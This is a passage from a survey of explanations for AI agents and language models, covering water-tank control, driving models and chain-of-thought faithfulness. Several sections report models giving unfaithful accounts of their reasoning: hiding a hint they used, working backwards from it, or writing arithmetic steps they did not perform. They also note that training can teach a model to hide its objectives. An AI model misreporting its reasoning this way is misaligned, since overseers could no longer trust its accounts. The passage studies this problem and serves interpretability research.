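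### TalkToAgent

*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a neural network. Its test case is a standard control problem with four connected water tanks. The agent sets the voltages of two pumps to keep the water in the two lower tanks at levels an operator chooses. Each pump affects both lower tanks, so correcting one level can disturb the other.

An operator can type a question about the agent in ordinary English. A language model in the role of coordinator, GPT-4.1 by default, chooses a program to answer it. The programs calculate three kinds of result:

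- **Influential variables.** A method called DeepSHAP starts from the difference between the agent's action and a typical action, and divides it among the agent's inputs. Here these are the four water levels and the distance of each lower tank from its target.
- **Expected outcomes.** A simulation runs the policy forward and breaks the total expected reward down by time and by goal. In symbols, Q(s, a) = E[Σₖ Σₜ γᵗ r(t, k)], where r(t, k) is the reward for goal k at time t, and γ discounts later rewards.
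- **Counterfactuals.** The simulation runs again with different actions, and the program compares the results.

A question about counterfactuals can name an exact voltage, describe a style of control, or propose a whole new policy. For a style such as "conservative", the program smooths the agent's actions with the formula

new action = previous new action + α (agent's action − previous new action)

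A value of α below one makes the voltage change more gradually. With α = 0.3, if the voltage is 4 and the agent would raise it to 6, the conservative version raises it only to 4.6. The language model has to choose an α that fits the operator's word.

For a new policy, such as a simple on-off controller, a language model writes the code. A second instance checks whether the resulting behaviour matches the request, and a third suggests corrections if the code fails. After the calculation, another instance, the explainer, uses the resulting graphs and a description of the tanks to write a short answer.

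One sample question is which variable contributed most to the agent's decision at a certain moment. According to the answer, the second tank's distance from its target had the strongest effect on pump 1, with a contribution of +5.8, and the first tank's distance had the strongest effect on pump 2, with a contribution of −1.35. An operator could not easily learn this by watching the pumps, and such information could help them anticipate the agent.

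The evaluation mostly covers the steps before the explainer writes anything. The researchers tested on 90 questions whether the coordinator chose the right kind of program. GPT-4.1 did so for 97.5 per cent of them when the prompt included a few examples, and the smallest model tested did so for 88.7 per cent. GPT-4.1 also always extracted the right details from the question, such as times, voltages and values of α. To test the generated policies, the researchers ran ten questions seven times each. The correcting instance substantially reduced the number of attempts and failures.

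They evaluated the written answers only by discussing examples. They did not count how many statements were true, and no operators took part. This matters because the answers can claim more than the results show. When asked what the agent was trying to achieve, the explainer wrote that its action was "primarily aimed at" correcting the second tank, and cited a large penalty for that tank just after the action. The penalty shows only that the tank's level was far from its target. It would have been large whatever the agent was aiming at. Only a comparison with other actions could show whether this action was better for the second tank.

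In one of the researchers' own examples, the wording of the explanation differs between the main text and the supplement. When the target for the first tank changes, its water level at first moves the wrong way, and an operator asks why the agent doesn't temporarily do the opposite to prevent this. According to the main text, the opposite action would immediately relieve the problem in the first tank but make it worse in the second. According to the full answer in the supplement, it makes the problem worse and destabilizes both tanks. The simulation gives the same result every time, so unless the researchers changed it between the two versions, at least one description misreports the graph or leaves out something important in it.

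### Errors in the calculation and in the wording

When a system calculates a reason and then puts it into words, either step can go wrong. A mistake in the calculation is hard to notice in the text, because the explainer describes a wrong number as fluently as a right one. Kim, Chen and colleagues corrected a mistake in their DeepSHAP program, which slightly changed the published contribution values. Their main conclusions still held, but an operator who read only the sentences could not have known that the earlier values were wrong.

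A calculation can also run correctly and still describe something other than the agent. TalkToAgent takes its expected outcomes from a simulation of the tanks, not from the agent's estimates of future reward. If the simulation differs from the real tanks, or the agent's estimates are poor, the text will describe a future that the agent's choice was not based on.

Counterfactuals may also describe impossible situations. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, studied an agent that moves bicycles between stations in a simulated sharing scheme. They tested four methods on 100 decisions. To explain a decision, each method looks for a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. One method generates this situation with a neural network, and only 82 per cent of its results obeyed basic constraints, such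 as that no station holds more bikes than it has room for. The other three search among situations the agent could reach, and all their results obeyed the constraints.

The safer methods took 35 to 191 seconds per explanation, while the trained neural network took less than a millisecond. A passenger who wants to know why the car just braked cannot wait half a minute, so a developer may be tempted to accept some impossible alternatives to get a faster answer.

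Describing numbers in words requires a boundary between "high" and "low", and a badly placed boundary can make a sentence misleading. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mobile phone networks, where an agent tilts antennas to improve reception. An expert might call a signal strong above 13 decibels, while the agent's behaviour changes at around 10. A sentence that uses the expert's boundary will be wrong about the agent for every signal between the two values.

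Terra and colleagues measure such errors by turning the text back into rules. Their system produces explanations such as "I tilt the antenna up when interference is below medium and throughput is low". A program then applies these conditions to the situations the agent faced and predicts its actions. The best version predicted 80.9 per cent of the actions correctly across the antenna task and three simple control problems. It reached 93.7 per cent on the control problem in which a car has to build momentum to climb a hill.

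This tests whether the text lets a reader predict what the agent will do, at least a reader who applies it as strictly as a program does. The system fills in sentence templates that preserve every condition, so most of the remaining errors must come from the calculation, which sorts continuous measurements into a few levels and discards rare situations. Terra and colleagues also had three language models write the sentences, but the models left out some information and presented some badly.

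Language models can also introduce false information when they put results into words. Ding and colleagues found that LLaMA tends to answer counting questions with particular numbers, such as 10 and 20, regardless of what the driving model has detected. TalkToAgent's explainer has more opportunity to make this kind of error because it is instructed to relate the results to how the tanks work. When it attributes an effect to the connections between the tanks, the operator cannot tell whether that explanation comes from the calculation or from the description in its prompt.

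Fixed sentences avoid these errors, but people may find them much less useful. In the search and rescue study by Zhang and colleagues, participants saw explanations that included the decision tree's tests in a fixed format and GPT-4's rewording of such tests. The odds of correctly predicting the agent's next move were about 18 times higher with GPT-4's version than with the fixed format, and about four times higher than with no explanation.

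This result also weakens the claim that only text drawn from a system's internal state lets people predict what the system will do. The tree only imitates the agent's behaviour, yet text based on it improved people's predictions. The text has to contain accurate information about how the agent behaves in different situations, and the internal state is only one source of that information. The internal state may be the more practical source for a self-driving car, because the trees in this study take a short list of facts as input, such as which rooms the agent has explored, and can't work from camera images.

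## Written steps that produce the answer or the manoeuvre

When one network acts and another explains its actions, the quality of the explanation is limited by the connection between them. A system that reached its decision by writing would not need such a connection, because the text would be the steps that produced the decision. Correcting a mistake in the text would then correct the result.

Ling and colleagues claim this advantage for mathematics in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*. They consider their model more faithful because its written solution "gives rise to the answer", whereas systems such as the Frogger commentator produce plausible descriptions of decisions already made.

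The model also needed the solutions to learn the task, because with only questions and answers there are too many possible calculations to search through. A written solution gives the intermediate results, so the model only has to find the few operations that lead from one result to the next.

### A hidden program behind the words

The model generates a program, a sequence of instructions, and running it produces the solution. Each instruction applies one of 22 operations and either adds the result to the text or stores it in a memory that the reader never sees. One operation writes a word. Others do arithmetic, such as adding, dividing or counting combinations, and others convert between text and numbers.

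One problem asks for the probability that two cards drawn together from a pack of 52 are both kings. The solution counts all the possible pairs of cards, then the pairs of kings, and divides. In full, the arithmetic is:

52C2 = (52 × 51) / 2 = 1326

4C2 = (4 × 3) / 2 = 6

6 / 1326 = 1/221

Here nC2 is the number of ways to choose two things from n. The program for this solution begins with 14 instructions that write "Let s be the sample space. Then n(s) =", one word or symbol at a time. The next eight instructions are:

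| Instruction | Result | Destination |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the fifth word of the question to a number | 52 | Memory |
| Write that number | 52 | Text |
| Write "C" | C | Text |
| Write "2" | 2 | Text |
| Write "=" | = | Text |
| Convert the "2" in the text to a number | 2 | Memory |
| Count the ways to choose 2 from 52 | 1326 | Memory |
| Write that number | 1326 | Text |

The 1326 in the text is the result of calculating 52C2, and the 2 in that calculation comes from the text itself. If the program had written a 3 instead, the same instructions would have produced 52C3, or 22,100. This is the strongest form of the third view, because the written line is part of the computation.

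Most of the text does not help produce the answer. Of the first 31 instructions in the published example, 26 only write a word or symbol. Some of them write the phrase "event of getting 2 kings out of 4", which explains why the next line uses a 4 and a 2. The same arithmetic instructions would produce 6 even if the phrase mentioned queens, because the design ties only the calculated numbers to operations, not the stated reasons.

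### What the training rewards

The human solutions came without programs, so the model had to find programs that reproduce them. Training raises the total probability of all such programs:

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over every program z that writes y

Here x is the question with its five answer options, and y is the human solution followed by the correct letter. There are far too many programs to list, so the researchers sample them with a search that builds the solution word by word. At each step, the search keeps only instructions that can produce the next word with at most one hidden intermediate value. This limit keeps the hidden calculation close to the written one, because a program can't do a long calculation in memory and then write only the result.

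The sum does not distinguish a correct calculation from a wrong one that happens to give the same number. In the kings problem, 4C2 and 4 + 2 both equal 6, so training would also reward a program that added the two numbers but wrote "4C2 = 6". The text would then name a calculation that the program had not done. The same program would fail on a problem that needed 5C2, which is 10, because 5 + 2 is 7. Such shortcuts should become rare with enough varied problems, but the formula does not exclude them.

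The final letter also does not have to follow from the working. An operation called Check looks up a calculated value among the options, so a program that has reached 1/221 can use it to return the letter C. But once the solution ends, the model may use any instruction that produces a letter from A to E, which seems to include writing one directly.

The dataset, now known as AQuA, began with 34,202 multiple-choice problems of the kind found in admission tests for graduate and business schools. Online workers wrote about 70,000 more, each modelled on an existing problem. After removing near copies of the test questions, the researchers had 100,949 problems for training, plus 250 for development and 250 for testing.

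Ling and colleagues' model chose the correct option in 36.4 per cent of the test problems, or 91 of 250. Guessing would score 20 per cent, and the standard encoder-decoder scored 20.8 per cent. The encoder-decoder had no arithmetic operations and often wrote little more than "Answer should be D". The problems that Ling and colleagues' model solved mostly needed one or two operations. In one, cakes are cut into 10 slices each, making 120 slices in total, and their model wrote "120 / 10 = 12 cakes. Answer is C". Ling and colleagues describe longer solutions as an unsolved problem.

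### Keeping the text without the program

Later researchers solved much harder problems using the text alone, without the program. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced chain-of-thought prompting. They gave a large language model a few problems with worked solutions, followed by a new question, and the model wrote out its own steps before answering. Large models solved many more word problems when they wrote out the steps. They had no separate arithmetic operations, so they predicted a number such as 1326 in the same way as any other word.

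There is good reason to expect written steps to help a language model solve a problem. The model performs a fixed amount of calculation for each word or fragment it produces, and a long problem may need more than that. Once the model has written an intermediate result, such as 1326, the number is part of its input and the model does not have to work it out again. Text can therefore serve as a memory for partial results, as paper does for a person.

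Researchers then trained models to write longer and more useful traces. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025), which applies the idea to driving, credits OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) with making the time spent on an answer "a tunable resource". Developers can let such a model write more to get a better answer.

DeepSeek-R1 learned by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, using a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ. The method then compares each attempt with the others:

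Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose a model attempts the kings problem four times and reaches 1/221 only once. With a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt gets a score of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Training makes everything in the correct attempt more likely, including its reasoning trace, and everything in the others less likely.

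This reward selects for text that tends to come before correct answers, which supports the view that the text is useful to the model. The reward does not depend on whether a person could follow the text or whether each line is true. A trace that reached the correct answer, 1/221, through two errors that cancelled out would get the same reward as one with no errors.

By late 2026, AI systems had proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and proof-checking software had verified some of the proofs. Long written reasoning clearly helps models solve problems, but this doesn't show how much an answer depends on particular steps. Researchers investigate that by editing the steps.

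### Wayve's driving commentators

Developers of driving models have also moved from commentary to text that comes before the action. In September 2023 the British company Wayve launched LINGO-1, which comments on driving scenes and answers questions such as "Why did you slow down?" Wayve trained it on commentary that expert drivers gave as they drove, according to the launch announcement, *Robot car talk*. Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, told Fortune (2023) that language was "such a powerful way" to make a driving AI safe, understandable and relatable.

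Wayve also presented LINGO-1 as a way to learn what affected the model's driving decisions. But the announcement describes it as an "open-loop driving commentator", meaning its output did not control the car. Like the Frogger commentator, it learned from what people said about their own actions, and those remarks contained no information about the network steering the car.

Its successor, LINGO-2, used one language model for both tasks. IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary* describes how a vision model converts camera images into tokens, the units of input that a language model processes. The language model receives these tokens along with the car's speed and route, and produces a trajectory and a commentary. In a demonstration, LINGO-2 changed lanes, slowed for traffic and stopped at red lights. The commentary and the trajectory are more likely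 to draw on the same information because they share a network, but they could still draw on different parts of it.

### Labelling causes for Alpamayo-R1

NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 writes one or two sentences before it plans a trajectory. The researchers want these sentences to be a "functional component" of the driving as well as an aid to interpretation. They argue that earlier datasets could not teach this because of three common faults in their explanations:

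- Some are too vague to imply any particular action, such as advice to be cautious.
- Some mention circumstances that have little to do with the decision, such as sunny weather.
- Some cite events that had not yet happened, because the annotator had watched the whole video.

To avoid these faults, the researchers created the Chain of Causation dataset. Annotators must choose from a fixed list of decisions, with at most one for speed and one for steering. The list has seven speed decisions, such as yielding or following the car ahead, and eight steering decisions, such as changing lanes or moving aside within the lane.

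The researchers also control what the annotator sees. They pick a moment about half a second before the car changes its behaviour. The annotator first watches only the two seconds before this moment and notes anything that could influence the decision, such as a pedestrian, a traffic light or a narrowing road. The tool then shows the next six seconds, and the annotator picks the decision the car carried out. Finally, the annotator writes an explanation using only the causes noted in the first stage, plus any relevant route instructions or traffic rules.

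Another annotator checks the result against a list of rules. One rule is to prefer the immediate cause to a background condition. If a car stops behind another car waiting at a red light, the explanation should mention the car ahead, not the light.

People labelled or verified only about a tenth of the dataset, which contains 700,000 video segments. Language models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest by a similar procedure, with the recorded trajectory as an additional input. GPT-5 also evaluated 2,000 samples by answering true-or-false questions about whether each explanation named the right decision and a valid cause. The structured explanations scored 132.8 per cent higher for cause and effect than free-form ones. GPT-5's answers agreed with people's in 92 per cent of cases, though using the same model to label and to judge may still bias the scores towards the kind of explanation it tends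 to produce.

These rules produce much more precise sentences than those in BDD-X, Kim and colleagues' dataset of dashcam explanations, but each sentence is still an observer's guess about a recorded drive. The sentences can't describe how Alpamayo-R1 makes decisions, because the model learns to drive partly from them. If the model's own explanations are faithful, it must be because of how its trajectory depends on the text.

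### From the sentence to the trajectory

Alpamayo-R1's language model, Cosmos-Reason, takes in camera images and the car's recent movement, then writes its explanation. For each image or text token, it stores arrays of numbers that its attention mechanism can use later. A smaller network, the trajectory decoder, receives these arrays, so it gets the language model's internal record of the explanation rather than its text.

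The decoder's output is a list of 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures, which set the car's speed and steering for each tenth of a second. It starts with random numbers and improves them in small steps:

new plan = plan + δ × v(plan, observations, reasoning)

The network computes the function v, which specifies how to change the plan. With δ = 0.1, turning the random numbers into a finished plan takes ten steps. Equations of motion then convert the plan into points on the road.

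The decoder v takes both the reasoning text and the observations as input. The text can therefore affect the car's path, but information about the scene can also bypass the text, as in the language models that Jia and colleagues studied. If the explanation mentions a cyclist, the decoder could respond to the text, the image of the cyclist, or both.

The labelling procedure gives the decoder some incentive to use the text, because the annotator had seen what the driver did. When a car could pass an obstacle on either side, the images alone may not show which side the driver chose, but a training sentence such as "nudge right" does. A decoder that uses the sentence will therefore make better predictions in training. The reason for the manoeuvre is less helpful. Once the text gives the direction, adding that construction barriers are the cause may improve the prediction little.

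NVIDIA's results fit this account. The researchers trained three versions of a small model on the same video segments and tested them on difficult scenes. They measured error as the average distance, over six seconds, between the recorded path and the closest of six predicted paths. The version that produced only trajectories had an error of 0.994 metres. The error was 0.928 metres for the version that wrote only simple actions, such as accelerating or steering left, and 0.868 metres for the version that wrote explanations first, a reduction of about 12 per cent from trajectories alone. Naming actions without giving reasons therefore accounted for about half of the improvement.

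On a broader set of scenes, the improvement was smaller. The small model's error fell from 0.971 to 0.955 metres without route information, and from 0.834 to 0.794 metres with it. A larger model's error fell from 0.976 to 0.908 metres without route information.

The researchers also let the model control a simulated car in 75 difficult scenarios. It left the road in 11 per cent of them, compared with 17 per cent for the version without text. The rate of close encounters with other road users fell from 4 to 3 per cent, but the reported uncertainties are two to three percentage points, so this difference could easily be chance. The average distance between incidents rose from 0.38 to 0.50 kilometres. When the researchers counted only the close encounters that were the car's fault, the distances for the two versions were almost equal, at 0.87 and 0.86 kilometres.

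These experiments support the claim that learning to write explanations improves driving. They are weaker evidence that the car follows the explanation, because the extra training may also have taught the network to represent the scene better. Separating the two effects would require changing the text in a trained model and checking whether the driving changes.

On NVIDIA's hardware, the full calculation takes 99 milliseconds, and writing about 40 tokens of explanation takes up 70 of them. The researchers treat 100 milliseconds as the usual limit for real-time driving, so there is almost no time for a longer explanation.

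The paper also describes a final round of reinforcement learning, meant partly to stop the text from contradicting the trajectory. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) reports that the released Alpamayo-R1 had only supervised training, while its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, also had reinforcement learning.

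### AutoVLA and ORION

Some driving VLAs connect text and trajectory more directly than Alpamayo-R1 does, and others less directly. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats movements as additional words in a language model's vocabulary. It groups short stretches of recorded driving into 2,048 typical movements, each lasting half a second and defined by a change in position and heading. After the reasoning text, the model produces ten of these movement tokens, which make up a five-second trajectory.

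The model predicts each token from the images, the navigation instruction, the state of the car and all earlier tokens, so the reasoning text is part of the direct input to every movement. This is as close as a driving model comes to a language model that writes out a solution before the answer, though the images remain available throughout.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote most of AutoVLA's training explanations. It described the scene, picked out the important objects, predicted what other road users would do and gave the appropriate action. Zhou and colleagues gave the model the true action as a hint, which greatly reduced nonsensical output. People checked 3,000 of the explanations and found 88.8 per cent correct.

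Because of the hint, the larger model worked backwards from a known action to a reason for it. AutoVLA then learns to produce the same text before the action, as if the reason had come first. This may make no difference when a manoeuvre has an obvious cause. But when the driver reacted to something the cameras missed, the larger model will still have produced a reason to fit the action, and AutoVLA will learn to do the same.

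The explanations improved planning only when there was enough data. With fewer than 50,000 training samples from one of the datasets, a version that learned only trajectories did at least as well on the overall driving score as the version with explanations.

AutoVLA also has a fast mode that skips the reasoning. The model writes a short fixed statement that no reasoning is needed, then produces the movement tokens. This takes about one second, compared with more than ten in the slow mode. Zhou and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO, using a reward for good driving minus a penalty for long reasoning. The driving score rose from 80.54 to 89.11, and the average running time fell by 66.8 per cent because the model wrote less in simple scenes.

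This result indicates that the model can drive in simple scenes without written reasoning, so any reasons it writes there may be unnecessary to the decision. If a developer removes unnecessary text to save time, passengers will get no explanation for most of what the car does. The remaining text should be more closely connected to the driving, because the penalty discourages the model from writing anything that does not improve the trajectory.

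Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ORION*, chose a different connection. Their language model answers a series of questions about the scene, its recent history and the right action. In the last answer it produces a special planning token. The planner receives only the array of numbers that represents this token, and generates the trajectory from it. In symbols, the language model produces the token s from

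p(s | scene, history, question, answers)

and the planner produces the trajectory a from p(a | s). The written answers come before the token, so they can influence it through the language model's attention. But the planner itself never receives the text, and the token can also carry information that the language model took straight from the images. Nobody can read the token to find out which it contains.

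To train this connection, Fu and colleagues use one small network to convert the token, and another to convert the recorded trajectory, into probability distributions of the same form. They then penalise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which aligns the token with the correct path. This penalty does not use the written answers. Kim and colleagues used the same divergence in 2018 to align attention maps.

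This arrangement drove far better than one that wrote the trajectory as text. In a simulated test with 220 short routes, ORION completed 54.62 per cent successfully, while a version with the same cameras and language model that wrote its trajectory as text completed 13.14 per cent. Zhou and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction, with a driving score of 80.54 for movement tokens and 71.31 for coordinates written as text. Ordinary text seems poorly suited to exact positions, so developers have reason to do the last part of the calculation in another form.

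ORION also drives better when it is trained to answer questions. When Fu and colleagues left out most of the question-answering tasks in training, the success rate fell to 44.66 per cent. ORION's planner receives no text, so the language training improved the driving without the written words acting directly on the trajectory. The same could be true of part of Alpamayo-R1's improvement.

Other models plan without using their written reasoning at all. Manalu and colleagues excluded OmniDrive from their experiments for this reason. By contrast, the model in *Counterfactual VLA* first proposes a series of simple actions, then reasons about whether they are safe, and can revise them before the car moves. Comparing the proposal with the revision would show whether the plan changed after the reasoning, which a single explanation cannot show.

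### Developers' claims about interpretability

Developers present these designs as explanations as well as ways to improve driving. The *Alpamayo-R1* paper lists "human-readable decision rationales" among the benefits of reasoning in text. Fu and colleagues describe the "surprising interpretability" of their method, ORION, and show examples in which its trajectory follows its stated action. NVIDIA's *Which autonomous driving models can explain their decisions in natural language* (2026) promotes Alpamayo 1.5 as a model whose explanations improve safety auditing and build trust. On another page, NVIDIA calls this feature "explicit decision explainability" and gives an example in which Alpamayo 1.5 writes that it is moving left to keep further from construction cones in its lane.

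An auditor relying on that sentence would want to know whether the cones caused the movement. Alpamayo-R1's design allows this but does not guarantee it, and good driving scores can't confirm it. Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of four driving VLAs (both Alpamayo models, AutoVLA and ORION) and found that the trajectory often depended only weakly on the text.

NVIDIA's researchers make a more modest claim, which doesn't depend on the text being the reasoning that produced the manoeuvre. They suggest that a stated reason could allow safety checks while the car is driving. A program could compare the manoeuvre in the text with the planned trajectory and raise an alarm if, for example, the stated manoeuvre is to stop for a pedestrian but the car is about to accelerate. This would catch contradictions between the text and the plan, but not a wrong reason given for the right manoeuvre.

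## The case that the text does not show the mechanism

A model may solve more problems or drive better when it writes before it answers or acts, even if its text is a poor guide to how it reached its decision. Barez, Wu and colleagues make the fullest case for this in their position paper *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026, first released in 2025). Sceptics draw on three separate arguments, about how models learn to write, how they calculate, and how badly people sometimes explain their own choices.

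### How models learn to explain

A language model first learns to write by predicting text that people wrote. People who explain how they added two numbers usually describe carrying, so the model learns to describe carrying, regardless of how it does the addition. If developers then apply reinforcement learning, as with DeepSeek-R1, the reward depends on the answer and not on whether the reasoning is true. Neither kind of training compares the text with the model's internal process, so sceptics see no reason to expect the two to match.

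Training that doesn't require accurate reports might still produce them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Self-Interpretability* by training GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, such as ceiling height, and chose the option with the higher weighted total. The training data contained 5,000 choices but not the weights.

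In new conversations, the researchers asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. Its reports correlated at 0.54 with the weights its choices revealed. For the original GPT-4o, without this training, the correlation was only 0.10, so common sense about condos can't explain the result. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74 for characters whose weights the model had not seen.

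This is good evidence that a model's reports can match its behaviour for reasons other than luck. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights. The weights also summarize which factors mattered to the choices, not how the network combined those factors. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the model introspects at all.

### Two paths to 95

Even a model that learned to report its calculation accurately would have to describe it one step at a time, though a network does many calculations at once. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to particular things, and mapped how these affect one another.

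One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates another for sums near 92. A second path computes the last digit, 5, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. This is partly right, because the model did use 6 and 9 to find the last digit, but it got the tens digit from the estimate. If the estimate had been 88, the same method would have given 85. A pupil who forgot to carry would also write 85, but reminding the model to carry would not correct its estimate.

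The researchers also tested whether such features cause the model's output. The feature for 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted that volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960 came out in 1995. When they replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Other models add by different methods, which don't look like carrying either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, and proposed that the models add by combining rotations. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes an addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations.

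The addition example has an important limit as evidence about reasoning traces. Claude wrote "95" before anyone asked for an explanation, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer. Barez and colleagues also cite a case from the same research in which the model wrote its reasoning before its answer. The researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that passed through 0.8 and ended at 4. The researchers found from its internal activity that it had worked backwards from the hint to find an intermediate value that would lead to 4. The written calculation presented these steps in the opposite order.

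Barez and colleagues add that a network may follow several routes to an answer at once. It might find the square root of 144 by remembering that 12 × 12 = 144, by calculating, and by matching similar problems. A written solution usually mentions only one of these. Having several routes also makes it harder to interpret experiments that delete a step from the solution. If the answer stays the same, the step may have been irrelevant, or the network may have reached the answer by another route.

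Text cannot fully transcribe a parallel calculation, but it can summarize one accurately. Claude could have written that it estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately, which would have been no longer than the explanation it gave. The explanation was inaccurate because Claude had learned in training to add one way and describe addition another, not because the method could not be put into sentences.

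### People who misreport their reasons

Psychologists have found a similar mismatch in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly.

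Nisbett and Wilson also discuss a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most then thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint Maier had found useless. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

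Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer questions about why they acted by judging what seems a plausible cause, often using explanations common in their culture. One of their examples is "I came to a stop because the light started to change." The annotators of BDD-X gave the same kind of reason for drives they had only watched. In several experiments, observers who had only read a description of the situation made predictions that resembled the participants' mistaken reports. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups drew on the same general knowledge.

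*Stranger than Fiction* describes answers like the participants' as confabulation, which involves no intention to deceive. Similarly, a model's false explanation is not by itself evidence of deception.

Nisbett and Wilson expect people's reports to be accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and they admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to make mistakes. Some shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the philosophical objection that position was a cause of the shoppers' decision process, not part of the process itself, so their failure to notice it does not discredit introspection.

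People showed more self-knowledge in more recent experiments. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes or films that varied in nine attributes, then report how much each attribute had mattered. The average correlation between the reported weights and those inferred from the choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a study of films. Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices and could earn money for accuracy. Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts no such advantage. However, the attributes were all plausible reasons for choosing a home or a film, so the results do not contradict the finding about stockings.

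The comparison with people shows that a speaker can sincerely give a fluent, convincing reason that is wrong. A model may have more or less access to its own calculations than a person does, so the comparison cannot show whether language models do this, or how often. Barez and colleagues present it as an analogy and warn against treating models as people.

A defender of reasoning traces could argue that people rely on each other's imperfect explanations, so it may seem unfair to demand more from a model. Barez and colleagues reply that in critical fields, other evidence, such as official documents, is available to check what people say. They add that training can teach a model to hide its objectives, which people are not normally trained to do. They also note that researchers may examine a model's internal activity in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts.

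### The position paper's demands

Barez and colleagues set four requirements for written reasoning to count as a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step matters to the conclusion. If replacing a step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion depends on the reasoning, not on an unstated factor such as a hint.
- **Completeness.** The text discloses every critical cause, though not every internal calculation.
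- **Soundness.** The reasoning follows the appropriate standards, such as those of logic.

They illustrate several of these with a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. The longest side is 13, so the perimeter is 30. Suppose a model writes that the longest side is 16, but later uses 13 to get 30 without mentioning the correction. Using 16 would give 33, so the model must have done a calculation that it did not write down.

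The soundness requirement is questionable, because a model that reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately has given a faithful explanation. Barez and colleagues concede this when they say that soundness is not strictly necessary, yet they also call the four requirements jointly necessary. Their argument depends mostly on the first three.

The researchers worry that developers already rely on the text in practice. In their example, a car's vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the car reports in text that there are no obstacles. Engineers who trusted the text would look for the wrong fault. To find out how common such reliance is, the researchers had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought. In 217 of them, the method or a safety argument depended on the text reflecting the model's internal computation. The proportion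 was higher among papers on autonomous systems, at 14 of 37.

These counts are rough. The first version of the paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), reported 244 papers in total and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. People who checked 100 papers for the new version agreed with GPT-4o to within one level, on a five-level scale, 80 per cent of the time.

The paper's recommendations are milder than its title. Barez and colleagues want researchers to stop treating reasoning text as sufficient evidence of how a model works, to test rigorously whether the text is faithful, and to report the results alongside any claim of interpretability. They still support using the text for communication and for monitoring models.

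### Incomplete but informative text

Much of the evidence for unfaithful text comes from experiments with hints. Barez and colleagues report that when a hint gave away an answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful, because the steps it does include may still have helped produce the answer.

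They tested three small models on multiple-choice questions with hints such as a Stanford professor's opinion. In at least 80 per cent of the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, its text did not mention the hint. But when they replaced these texts with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60 per cent of cases for one model and type of hint. A further analysis found that part of a hint's effect on the answer passed through the text even when the text did not mention the hint.

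Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. The chance that at least one of 16 texts from gemma-3-4b-it would mention the professor's hint was close to 90 per cent. They take this as a sign that a single text leaves things out because it is a compressed account. But this measure can be high even when few texts mention the hint. If each text had only a 10 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent, and a user normally reads only one text. Extra attempts also made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or marked with black squares.

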